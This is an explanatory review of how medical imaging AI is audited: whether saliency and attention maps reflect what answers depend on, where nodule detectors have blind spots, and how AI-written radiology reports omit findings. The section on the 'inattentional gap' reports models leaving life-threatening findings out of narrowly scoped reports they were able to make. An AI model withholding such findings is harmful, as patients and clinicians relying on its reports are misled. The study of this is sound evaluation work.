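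Another test reveals the image a little at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. A good map should make the score rise faster than a random order would. The DenseNet classifier's map improved the result from 0.666 to 0.690, a gain of 0.024. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this gain as a real effect and describe the VLMs' effects as uniformly small, but some of the VLMs' effects also reached 0.024.

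The negative correlations are also weak. A correlation of −0.1 means that one ranking accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the other. On 300 questions about VinDr-CXR, a collection from the two Hanoi hospitals, the correlations for the same three versions of MedGemma were +0.05 to +0.06. Attention was probably nearly unrelated to what the answers depended on, rather than directed away from it.

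The results also do not show that a classifier's Grad-CAM map would agree better with occlusion, because the paper reports the correlation between map and occlusion only for the VLMs. Qiu points out that the study used classifiers with Grad-CAM as positive controls, and concludes that the study's criticism, as published, does not extend to class activation maps on chest X-rays.

The case against using attention maps to judge reliance still holds. On PadChest, the MedGemma versions' occlusion maps had 15 to 18 percent of their mass inside the radiologist's box, while their attention maps had about 9 percent. The answers depended on the marked area considerably more than the attention maps suggested. Someone who saw that the area was dim on an attention map and concluded that MedGemma had made little use of it would often have been wrong.

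### Maps that follow the textbook

A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps with anatomical templates in a paper accepted for the 2026 MICCAI conference on medical image computing. According to The New Indian Express, the team tested the vision-language models MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on thousands of public chest X-rays. A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), says the X-rays came from three datasets, with an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax.

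None of the models' maps located the disease better than the templates did on typical cases. When the finding differed clearly from the average picture, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma produced maps that followed the individual image.

The tie on typical cases doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. When a disease is in its usual place, a map that follows the image and a template that ignores it will point to the same spot, so no overlap score can distinguish them. Only atypical cases can, and two of the four models showed no advantage on those. A map from either one could be dark over a lesion simply because lesions are rare in that spot.

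The team also had two radiologists judge maps from 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the regions the radiologists marked, but the radiologists rated MedGemma's maps higher. The researchers suggest that radiologists want to see an abnormality's surroundings as well as its exact site, so a broader map can be more useful than a tight one.

Radiologists may not find a heatmap useful even when it outlines the abnormality perfectly. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) tested some "heatmaps" that were drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax. Readers rated these maps useful in 19 of 30 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly, but not useful in 26 of 30 cases that it had missed. A map that highlights a pneumothorax beside the answer "no pneumothorax" is confusing, although someone investigating the miss would want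 exactly that map.

When the Hyderabad team removed diagnostic information, the models located findings less well. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, when a model's diagnosis is that there is no nodule, its heatmap is unlikely to mark one.

### MedFocus, an attempt at a better map

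Xiong and colleagues' paper (May 2026) offers a replacement for pixel-by-pixel maps. Their method, MedFocus, hides whole parts of the anatomy:

1. It aligns a normal reference X-ray with the patient's image and transfers the outlines of 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart. A segmentation model then cleans up the outlines.
2. It blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around some combinations, such as both lungs.
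3. For each version, it measures how much less probable the model's original answer has become.
4. It reports the region whose removal causes the largest drop.

If the answer consists of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the score for region *c* is

Δ*c* = Σₜ max(0, log *p*(*y*ₜ | original image) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | region *c* hidden)).

Suppose the answer is the single word "Yes", with a probability of 0.9, and hiding the heart lowers that probability to 0.3. The score for the heart is then log(0.9/0.3) = 1.1. If hiding any one region never cuts the probability of the answer by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image, meaning it could not tie the answer to any one region.

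To compare MedFocus with 11 existing methods, Xiong and colleagues needed to know which part of each image a model's answer depended on. They asked six VLMs about marked findings and kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an editing program erased the finding, and did not change it when the program edited the background instead. This is a better reference than a radiologist's box alone, because a model can answer correctly by relying on something outside the box.

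The table gives the average IoU for direct yes-or-no answers, with the same threshold for every existing method.

| Source of the X-rays | MedFocus | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 54.3% | 39.2% (gradient-weighted attention) |
| PadChest-GR | 33.0% | 22.7% (gradient-weighted attention) |
| VinDr-CXR | 14.9% | 13.6% (occlusion) |

MedFocus took its list of regions and its reference image from ImaGenome, which may partly explain why it did best there. It had almost no lead on VinDr-CXR. MedFocus returns whole structures, such as a lung or the heart, which can't fit tightly around a small lesion. On an X-ray, the most precise location it could give for the 60-year-old man's nodule would be "right lung". Pixel-level maps also have trouble with such findings. *XBench* (2025), a comparison of seven vision-language models, found their maps weakest on small and diffuse findings.

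The strict selection also kept only 2.3 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9 percent for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it. The results therefore describe the small minority of answers that clearly depended on the marked region. Xiong and colleagues also ran MedFocus on the questions that the models got wrong. On those questions, its regions generally overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes, and it more often failed to find any region that mattered.

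### Heatmaps of findings the model missed

Nearly all of these tests use images with a marked finding, and some include only cases the AI answered correctly. They measure whether a map highlights a lesion that somebody has already outlined, so they provide little evidence about whether a dark area on a new scan contains a missed one. The main exception is Chapagai and colleagues' study, which also includes maps for negative answers.

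Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet's maps for missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than its maps for correct negatives. In random pairs of one missed finding and one correct negative, the missed finding had the more concentrated map 65 percent of the time on the NIH images, 70 percent at Stanford and 78 percent in Hanoi. They interpret this as a sign of a near miss, in which the network had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The score alone already revealed most of these cases.

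Their localisation figures allow a more direct check. At Stanford, DenseNet gave 480 positive answers, of which about 254 were right, so it missed at least 573 of the 827 outlined findings. The heatmap's peak fell inside the outline for 54.1 percent of all 827 findings and 68.7 percent of those DenseNet reported. The peak was therefore inside the lesion for about half of the findings DenseNet missed.

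Some of those hits were easy. About 190 of the misses were enlarged hearts, which DenseNet's maps had hit 96 percent of the time on the NIH images. If the maps did equally well on the Stanford images, their brightest spot was still inside the lesion for roughly a quarter of the other misses, even though the model had answered no.

Heatmaps are also often off target when the model is right. At Stanford, when the transformer correctly reported a finding, the peak of its Grad-CAM map was outside the lesion 85 percent of the time. A radiologist who took an off-target map as a sign that the transformer had missed the lesion would have doubted most of its correct findings.

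We can conclude almost nothing about a VLM's answer from a cold region on its attention map, because attention had so little to do with the effect of hiding a patch. Cold regions are most informative for a classifier like DenseNet. Chapagai and colleagues show that the values on its class activation map, with the negative ones kept, add up to the score for a finding, apart from a constant. A cell with a value near zero therefore contributed almost nothing to that score, but this can also happen when the network processes a lesion and fails to recognise it.

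## Where systems miss findings in regions they did process

A blind spot is a location, density, size or type of finding for which a system's recall is low even though it processed the region. Nodules that a faulty crop cut off therefore do not count. An investigator can identify a blind spot only by counting hits and misses over many scans, because a single missed nodule can't show whether the system is generally poor at finding nodules of that kind or in that place.

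### Mapping a blind spot

1. Collect findings that experts or later tests have confirmed, including those the system reported as well as those it missed.
2. Set aside any that never reached the model, as far as the records allow.
3. Sort the rest by location, density, size and type.
4. Calculate the recall in each group, with a 95 percent confidence interval.
5. If one group looks weak, test it again on new scans.

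The first step matters because a list of misses alone can mislead. If the right upper lobe contains 40 percent of all the nodules and 40 percent of the missed ones, the system's recall there is the same as elsewhere, even though the list of misses makes it seem weak in that lobe.

Small groups easily produce false blind spots. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of nodules in every part of the lungs, and a hospital checks it on 60 nodules, 12 in each of the five lobes. The results might look like this:

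| Location | Found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lower lobe | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32–81% |
| Other four lobes | 41 of 48 | 85% | 73–93% |

The gap of 27 percentage points is consistent with chance, because the interval for the left lower lobe includes the true recall of 80 percent. The heart lies next to that lobe, so someone could easily blame it for the gap by mistake. A given lobe has a 7 percent chance of 7 or fewer hits, but the chance that at least one of the five lobes does that badly is 31 percent, so nearly a third of such audits would report a weak lobe in a detector that has none. Sorting the same nodules by density, size and type as well creates more groups and more false discoveries.

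The groups may also differ in more than one way. If the nodules in one lobe are smaller, their size may explain the low recall there. With enough nodules, a regression can estimate the effect of location among nodules of similar size and density.

### Faint nodules on low-dose CT

A ground-glass opacity is a hazy patch in the lung, denser than the tissue around it but faint enough that the vessels inside it remain visible. Some are early lung cancers. In *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial nodule detectors, one from United Imaging (Vendor A) and one from GE (Vendor B), on low-dose CTs from 100 patients at their hospital and 50 at another. Three senior radiologists agreed on the nodules, and the researchers counted only the most clinically significant one in each patient.

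Vendor A's system missed 19 of the 150 nodules and Vendor B's missed 22. Each missed 17 of the 46 ground-glass opacities. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Ground-glass found | Recall | Other nodules found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 29 of 46 | 63% (49–75%) | 102 of 104 | 98% (93–99%) |
| Vendor B | 29 of 46 | 63% (49–75%) | 99 of 104 | 95% (89–98%) |

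The intervals are far apart, so the weakness is almost certainly real for these two products. But Vendor A's version number seems to contain a date in November 2019, so newer software may do better.

Liang and colleagues also describe a "−730 HU blind spot", which their data do not establish. The ground-glass opacities that each system missed had an average density close to −730 HU at both hospitals, but the paper does not report the density of the opacities the systems found. If those also averaged −730 HU, density would not explain the misses. The missed opacities also varied widely in density, from −839 to −574 HU for Vendor B at the first hospital. Fainter opacities are plausibly harder to detect, since healthy lung is only slightly less dense, but showing a threshold would require measuring recall at each density.

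Watanabe and colleagues found no clear sign that the two detectors they tested were weaker on ground-glass nodules. But their scans included only 34 such nodules, and the estimate for the Fujifilm detector is consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to a small advantage. One of the two radiologists was clearly worse at finding ground-glass nodules than solid ones.

A product may miss faint nodules because it was not designed to detect them. Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, found that Siemens software missed 23 lesions that needed follow-up and underrated 6 more in a screening pilot of 990 women. The software detects only solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones, while the study's rules counted nodules of any density. The software missed none of the cancers treated by the end of the study.

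### The pleura, the vessels and the airways

Liang and colleagues say that both systems were prone to missing nodules that touch the pleura, but they do not report how many of these nodules the systems missed or found. They show one example, a partly hazy, partly solid nodule at the back of the right upper lobe that both systems missed.

They suggest that a lung mask excluded the nodule, but this is conjecture because they could not view a mask in either product. Masks do exclude pleural nodules, but a mask with a density threshold of −500 HU would keep a faint ground-glass opacity and remove only its denser parts. The detectors may equally have received the whole nodule and classified it as part of the chest wall.

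Watanabe and colleagues' data include 127 nodules next to the pleura, and neither detector was clearly worse at finding these than at finding other nodules. They excluded 13 lesions found to be on the pleura itself instead of in the lung. They tested different products from Liang and colleagues, so their result does not contradict Liang and colleagues' observation, but it is a reason not to assume that every commercial system has trouble near the pleura.

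The evidence on vessels is also limited. Vendor B missed two solid nodules at the first hospital. Liang and colleagues attribute both misses to confusion with nearby vessels or airways, and the one they illustrate was inside a bronchus. They did not compare recall for nodules beside vessels with recall for other nodules. Watanabe and colleagues made that comparison using 35 nodules beside vessels and found a clear effect for one radiologist but for neither detector.

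They did find that the Fujifilm detector was weaker in the central part of the lungs, where large vessels and airways crowd together. The published figures imply that it found 81 central nodules and missed 18, odds of 4.5 to 1, and found 234 peripheral nodules and missed 20, odds of 11.7 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.38, where a value below 1 means worse detection in the central lung. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the ratio was 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.71.

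By the same calculation, the Plusman detector found only 11 of 20 masses at least 30 mm across (55 percent), compared with 82 percent of smaller nodules. Watanabe and colleagues suspect this is because developers train such detectors mostly on small, solitary nodules from screening. Plusman also did somewhat worse on scans with ten or more nodules, but that result comes from only six patients. The researchers examined about a dozen characteristics for each detector, enough to expect roughly one false association by chance across the two.

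Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans*, built a detector specifically for nodules inside the airways, which radiologists often overlook. They trained and tested it on scans from 160 patients with airway nodules and 160 without, always testing on patients left out of training. At an average of one false positive per four scans in patients without airway nodules, it found 75 percent of all the nodules. Its recall for tumours depended on where they were and how they looked:

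| Tumours | Number | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any airway, with obvious signs such as collapsed lung beyond the tumour | 25 | 75% | 57–92% |
| Large airways, blocking at least three-quarters of the width | 28 | 96% | 88–100% |
| Large airways, blocking less | 16 | 94% | 79–100% |
| Smaller bronchi, without obvious signs | 23 | 52% | 31–72% |

The groups are small, but the gap between large and small airways is too wide to dismiss. Hendrix and colleagues suggest that the detector may have rejected tumours in the small bronchi as mucus or ordinary lung nodules, neither of which they had marked in the training scans. The lower figure for obvious tumours is less certain. If it is real, this may be because a tumour surrounded by collapsed lung no longer looks like a nodule.

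### Behind the heart and diaphragm on chest X-rays

On a chest X-ray, the heart and diaphragm hide parts of the lungs, and vessels and airways overlap at the hilum, where they enter each lung. Megat Ramli, Aizuddin and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review*, collected 34 studies of AI systems that detect lung nodules on chest X-rays. They reported recall of 30 percent at the hilum, 43.8 percent in the lower lung, and 21 to 22 percent behind the heart and diaphragm. One system found only 9 percent of central nodules but 64 percent of peripheral ones.

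These figures come from different studies, so they do not show how any one product's recall varies by region. The nodules also differed in how hard they were to detect. One study in the review used cancers that had gone undetected at first, which would lower recall in every region. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites recall of 50 to 64 percent at the hilum, but it also shows cancers near the hilum that AI software detected earlier than human readers did.

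Low recall behind the heart may simply mean that nodules there are hard to see. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, tested three models on 1,847 X-rays with suspected lung cancer. The models found 62.5 to 77.3 percent of the lesions, compared with 59.3 percent for the physicians who first read the X-rays. Recall fell as lesions became less visible, most sharply between those rated "subtle" and "very subtle". The paper does not report results by location, so it is unclear whether these models miss nodules behind the heart more often than equally faint ones elsewhere.

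Weak areas also differ between systems. The research model in *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images using Residual Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2023) located nodules much better in the middle and lower lobes than in the upper lobes. A hospital that relied on the usual warning about the lower lung would check the wrong area for this model's misses.

*Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an apparent blind spot with a different cause. The study compared commercial software with radiologists on X-rays from 1,506 patients. The software often missed pneumonia behind the heart and near the hilum, although the paper gives no counts by location. It also tended to miss fractured vertebrae because it analysed only the frontal view. The vertebrae appear in that view, but the fractures show best from the side.

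### When the blind spot is a whole diagnosis

Kale and Bajwa's audit shows how a single accuracy figure can hide a blind spot. They gave five open VLMs 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven findings. Each finding was present in 432 images and absent in another 432, with both sexes and three age groups equally represented. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score 50 percent. MedVLM-R1 nearly did this, answering "no" 98.6 percent of the time. The table gives recall for the other four models.

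| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
| Fluid around the lung | 79% | 70% | under 1% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | under 1% | 3% |
| Nodule | 43% | 54% | under 1% | 1% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
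| *Accuracy on all questions* | *70%* | *62%* | *53%* | *52%* |

The two models that found no pneumothorax were also close to guessing overall, so their averages suggested a problem but didn't show which diagnoses had failed. MedGemma better illustrates how a respectable average can conceal a problem. It had the highest accuracy, but it missed 62 percent of the pneumothoraces. Its recall for atelectasis was high, but it also wrongly reported atelectasis in 68 percent of the images without it. In principle, an average can hide even a complete inability to detect one finding. A model with 80 percent accuracy on six findings and 50 percent on the seventh would average 76 percent.

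Kale and Bajwa ruled out several explanations for the missed pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL found none with any of four wordings of the question, and none in a sample of 100 at full resolution. Neither failing model found any of the 144 largest pneumothoraces in a second collection. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found only 4 percent. Lingshu, which shares a base model with HuatuoGPT-Vision, found two-thirds of the cases in the first collection, so the base model does not make the failure inevitable.

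Lowering the threshold for answering "yes" would not have solved the problem either. Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of only 2.6 percent on images with a pneumothorax. Ranking all the images by how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" gave an AUC of 0.586, so any threshold low enough to catch most cases would also have caused many false alarms.

### Inserting lesions

Real lesions are poorly suited to mapping recall across an organ because they are common in some places and rare in others. Researchers can insert artificial lesions wherever they need them. For example, they could take a scan without nodules, insert a solid 6 mm nodule at one position, run the detector, and repeat at the next position. The 60-year-old man's right lung has a volume of 2,800 mL, so spacing the positions 20 mm apart would give about 350 of them. Running the detector on the unedited scan shows whether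 it would have marked a spot without the inserted nodule. The test has to cover many patients because results from one lung are weak evidence of how the detector performs on other people's lungs.

*Automatic detection of small lung nodules on CT* describes an early version of this test, in which researchers added 266 simulated nodules to eight normal chest CTs. The program missed 11.4 percent of the nodules in the central zone of the lungs, 15.8 percent in the middle zone and 22.2 percent in the outer zone. Because the researchers had built the program, they could also see at which step it missed the nodules. It never detected 15, and it detected another 27 but then deleted them as false positives.

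Researchers can also search for the kinds of nodule that are hardest for a detector to recognise. In *No Surprises* (2020), an algorithm repeatedly adjusted synthetic nodules to make a network reject them. The nodules that the network rejected tended to be small, with a round ground-glass part, a type that was rare in the real training scans. Adding such nodules to the training data enabled the network to recognise most of them.

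In *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial detectors on scans of a model human chest with physical nodules placed inside it. A computer program randomly chose the lung segment, size and density of each of the 169 nodules. The researchers scanned each arrangement at three radiation doses.

| Detector | Solid, lowest dose | Ground-glass, standard dose | Ground-glass, low dose | Ground-glass, lowest dose |
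|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 95% | 93% | 87% | 65% |
| Siemens Lung CAD | 85% | 46% | 51% | 52% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 95% | 96% | 92% | 71% |
| LungDoc | 97% | 97% | 91% | 78% |

Three of the four detectors were slightly weaker on ground-glass nodules at the standard dose and much weaker at the lowest dose. Blind spots can therefore depend on the scanning protocol as well as the software, so a hospital that lowers its dose should check again for blind spots. Location also affected recall for three of the four detectors.

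The nodules in Chen and colleagues' model were smooth spheres placed in the gaps between vessels, so the test did not include irregular nodules or nodules touching a vessel, which may be harder to find. Each nodule also appeared in 18 sets of images, so the 3,042 nodule images contain much less independent information than the same number of images of different nodules would.

### How realistic the insertions are

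Digitally inserted lesions can have irregular shapes and sit in real anatomy, but they have to look like disease. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a radiologist tried to tell 50 synthetic nodules from 50 real ones and was right about 66 percent of them in close-up crops and 56 percent in whole lung volumes, which is near chance. *LesionStudio* (2026) reports a similar test on emission tomography, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. A physician found 26 of 30 inserted lesions and could not tell them from the patients' own (AUC 0.49). These results are encouraging but imprecise, because each test had only one reader.

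An inserted nodule that fools a radiologist may still contain traces of editing that a model can detect, so it helps to compare a detector's recall on synthetic and real nodules. *NodMAISI* (2025), which describes a program for generating chest CTs with nodules at chosen positions, reports this comparison on two collections. On one, a detector's average recall was 0.68 on real scans, 0.69 on NodMAISI's scans and only 0.39 on scans from an older generator, MAISI-v2. Testing with only the older generator would have made the detector look much weaker than it was. If a generator draws nodules badly in one part of the lung, the map will show a blind spot there that is caused by the generator.

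A radiologist should check that the inserted lesions are visible, especially where the detector seems weak. Using a second detector for this check is quicker but risky, because it would discard lesions that both detectors tend to miss.

### Looking for the cause in a closed product

All of these tests work on a product that returns only marks or answers. They can show where it is weak, but seldom why. Low recall at the pleura could mean that a mask removed the nodules before detection, that the detector misclassified them as chest wall, or that a filter deleted the detector's marks. Moving an inserted nodule away from the pleura in small steps would locate the weak zone precisely, but a sudden rise in recall would fit all three explanations.

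If the operator can change the product's threshold, lowering it can help show why the system missed findings. In Hendrix and colleagues' study, allowing four times as many false positives in patients without airway nodules raised recall for tumours in the smaller bronchi only from 52 to 57 percent. Most of the missed tumours must therefore have scored far below the original threshold or never become candidates. If recall had risen to 90 percent, the threshold would have been the main cause of the misses.

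Accurate miss rates for each type of nodule can also help an investigator decide what to check first after a miss. Suppose that a faulty crop cuts off 1 percent of nodules, whatever their density, and that the detector misses 3 percent of the solid nodules and 37 percent of the ground-glass nodules that reach it. The crop would then account for a quarter of the missed solid nodules but only about 3 percent of the missed ground-glass ones. The 60-year-old man's nodule is solid, so if this detector had missed it, the crop would be well worth checking.

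## Findings left out of the report

An omission is a finding that is visible in the image but absent from the report. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) gave two radiologists this definition and asked them to look for omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports. The definition refers only to the image and the report, so it covers findings that were left out for quite different reasons.

If a system's report on the 60-year-old man's CT leaves out his nodule, and no threshold or filter removed a detection, the model may never have recognised the nodule.

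The system may also have recognised the nodule but left it out as outside the question, for example if it was asked to assess the kidneys for stones. Radiologists make similar choices. Doctors in intensive care often request a chest X-ray to check the position of a tube, and the report may not mention that the heart is mildly enlarged (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026, *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*).

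Or the report's format may have had no place for the nodule. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) describes a program that uses a table of 14 labels to correct AI-written chest X-ray reports. The table has no row for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, and the program dropped all eight mentions of it in 4,145 reports. Guo and colleagues consider this harmless because scoliosis is not a disease of the heart or lungs. But a form with fixed fields would lose a serious finding in the same way if it had no field for it.

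These cases need different repairs: a better model, a broader instruction or an extra field. To tell them apart, an investigator can ask the same model directly whether the scan shows a lung nodule. A "yes" suggests the model can recognise the nodule, provided it answers "no" on similar scans without one. The investigator can then restore the original instruction and format one at a time to see which one makes the model leave the nodule out of the report.

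### What silence about a region means

A chest CT shows dozens of structures, and a radiologist who has checked all of them may write about only a few. Someone reading the report therefore cannot tell whether an unmentioned region looked normal on careful inspection or contains something the radiologist overlooked.

Papers differ on what it means when a report does not mention a disease. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) says that doctors generally take silence to mean that the radiologist did not observe the disease. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) says that silence establishes neither presence nor absence, and that only an explicit statement such as "no pleural effusion" documents that there is no fluid around the lung. The two views are compatible, because doctors can interpret silence this way even though the report's text does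 not prove that the disease is absent.

An explicit statement about an organ does not prove that the system examined it carefully either. Radiology reports are full of standard sentences about normal organs, and a language model can reproduce them whatever the scan shows. Some scoring methods reward this. Roschewitz and colleagues give an example with GREEN, which uses a language model to compare a generated report with a radiologist's. The radiologist's report described large pleural effusions and small kidney stones among many normal structures. A generated report that repeated the normal statements, stated that there were no effusions and left out the stones scored 0.88, while a two-sentence report that correctly described the effusions scored 0.22.

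### The inattentional gap

In June 2026, Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task makes models leave out dangerous findings that they can otherwise report. The name refers to inattentional blindness, the effect that made radiologists overlook a gorilla while they searched for nodules. For each test case, the gap is

gap = *R*(open) − *R*(task),

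where *R* is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. Shin counts only cases with *R*(open) = 1, so a finding that the model cannot report under any instruction does not enter the gap.

The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of scans. Each combined one of eight nodules with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs) or free air under the diaphragm. Four models received each description twice, once with a request for a detailed work-up of the nodule and once with a request for all clinically significant findings. Two of the four, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding. The rate at which Haiku's answers were judged to mention it stayed the same when Shin left out Haiku's judgements of its own answers.

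| Model | Mentioned it in a nodule work-up | Mentioned it when asked for all findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | about 100% |

When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the dangerous finding in any of the 64 cases. This is less surprising, because the models were following the instruction. The work-up result is more worrying, because a request for details about a nodule does not rule out mentioning a collapsed lung.

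More capable models did not always do better. On 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although so many of its answers were empty that the work-up comparison had only 9 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when the instruction explicitly prohibited safety warnings. Shin suggests that companies weigh obedience against safety differently during training, but did not test this.

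Some models also mentioned the dangerous finding more often when their answers were longer. When asked a single question about the nodule, the models gave answers that averaged 189 characters and almost never included the finding. With three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88 percent of cases. The OpenAI models still never mentioned it.

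The answers to the open request show that the models could report the findings they had left out. But those findings were already in the text they received, so the experiment tests how models select what to report without requiring them to recognise anything in an image. It therefore cannot measure how often a narrow task makes them miss disease on a scan.

Shin's second experiment used 48 images, made by adding a yellow star or a faint disc over the left or right lung in 12 chest pictures. The same four models were asked either to count the ribs or to describe everything in the image, "including anything unexpected or artificial". When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku mentioned it in 50 percent of images and Sonnet in 54 percent. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79 to 96 percent.

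As a control, Shin ran the models on 11 of the pictures without an added object. None of the models reported an object while counting ribs. With the open instruction, GPT-4o wrongly reported an object in 36 percent of the unaltered pictures, so some of its apparent detections may have been guesses. All four models still distinguished pictures with an object from those without one better than chance.

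The comparison shows that the images contained enough information for the models to report the object, but not that the models had detected it while counting ribs. The open instruction prompted the models to look for this kind of object. A linear probe of the models' internal values during the counting task, like the ones Kale and Bajwa used for pneumothorax, would be a more direct test. The image set also had faults, including a drawing, a photograph of X-ray equipment and two duplicated scenes. The direction of the results stayed the same when Shin left these out.

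A star is also much easier to define than disease. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not calculate reliable rates because the judging models disagreed too often about real findings.

### Checks on a finished report

Shin also tried to fix this by having a second model compare GPT-4o mini's nodule report with the original description and look for critical findings that the report had left out. The second model found all 24. It also raised three false alerts on 24 matched descriptions without a dangerous finding. This is a good result for comparing two texts, but in a hospital the second model would have to find the disease in the image.

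RADAR works from the image and flags detector boxes that overlap none of a radiologist's marks. In the test by Vutukuri and colleagues, it flagged 204 of the 263 deleted marks, a recall of 0.78. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.44, so it also raised about 260 false flags.

Vutukuri and colleagues tried to reduce the false flags by having a classifier screen out normal images first. Precision rose to 0.48, but recall fell to 0.69 because the classifier also screened out images with subtle abnormalities. They kept the version without the classifier. RADAR is also limited because it needs boxes to compare, and most reports contain only text.

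RadRef scores the text of a chest X-ray report against the image, without a radiologist's report for comparison. It starts from a list of 69 findings:

1. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each finding, such as "Is there an effusion?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?" RadRef averages the probability of "yes" to the first with the probability of "no" to the second. A model that says yes to everything ends up near 0.5.
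2. Another model writes five free descriptions of the image. If four of the five mention a finding, RadRef raises its probability to at least 0.8.
3. A language model labels each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report.
4. If the image-based probability is *I*, the report earns *I* − 0.75 for asserting the finding, 0.25 − *I* for denying it and 0 for not mentioning it. RadRef then weights and combines these scores.

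When an effusion has *I* = 0.80, a report scores 0.05 for asserting it, −0.55 for denying it and 0 for leaving it out, so an omission lowers the score much less than a false denial. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' cases, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and a draft that omitted an effusion scored 0.04. After weighting, the effusion accounted for only 0.01 of the difference. Listing the high-probability findings that a report doesn't mention is a better way to find omissions than looking at its total score.

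The weights also reintroduce the problem of task scope. RadRef sorts findings by their relevance to the reason for the scan, and one in the top group counts 100 times as much as one in the bottom group. If an unexpected finding is in the bottom group, omitting it hardly affects the score.

To test RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues used 100 X-rays, each with a radiologist's report and an AI draft, and had two radiologists count the omissions in both. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.295 between RadRef and the radiologists' average, and 0.386 between the two radiologists. RadRef therefore agreed with the radiologists only a little less than they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was modest. In a larger set, 23 percent of radiologists' own reports scored lower than an empty report would have,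 and nobody checked whether the reports or the image-based probabilities were wrong.

The result also depends heavily on the model that reads the image. RadRef agreed with radiologists on which of two reports had fewer errors 73 percent of the time with the larger model, but only 43 percent with the smaller MedGemma-4B. If the model RadRef uses and the report writer both fail to recognise small nodules, RadRef will not flag a report that omits one.

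RadAgent, a system for chest CT, checks for omissions before it finishes the report. CT-CHAT writes a draft, and a language model then works through nine items: the airways, lungs, pleura, heart, vessels and mediastinum, upper abdomen, bones, chest wall, and devices such as catheters. For each item, the model can call tools that outline organs, select slices or answer questions about the scan. The model's instructions require the final report to mention every item.

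Roschewitz and colleagues report that this raised the average F1 for 18 diseases by 5.8 points over CT-CHAT's drafts, to about 22 out of 100. Most of the gain came from diseases that CT-CHAT often missed, as it should in a search for omissions. The final score is still low, and the check is only partly independent of the draft because one of RadAgent's tools for answering questions is CT-CHAT.

The model also may not follow a checklist in its instructions. When Roschewitz and colleagues trained the agent without a reward for following the list and making coherent tool calls, it stopped following the list. An auditor should therefore look for the tool calls in the log instead of assuming the system checked all nine items.

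CheXPoT breaks a draft report into separate claims, compares each with a classifier's results for the 14 labels, and removes claims that the classifier does not support. If the draft never mentions an effusion, there is no claim about it to compare, so this check cannot catch the omission.

Guo and colleagues tested CheXPoT on drafts by MedGemma-4B. Precision over all labels rose from 19 to 47 percent, but CheXPoT also removed many correct findings. The counts below are calculated from the published recall.

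| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Reported in the draft | Reported after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 444 | 196 | 99 |
| Enlarged heart | 188 | 100 | 66 |
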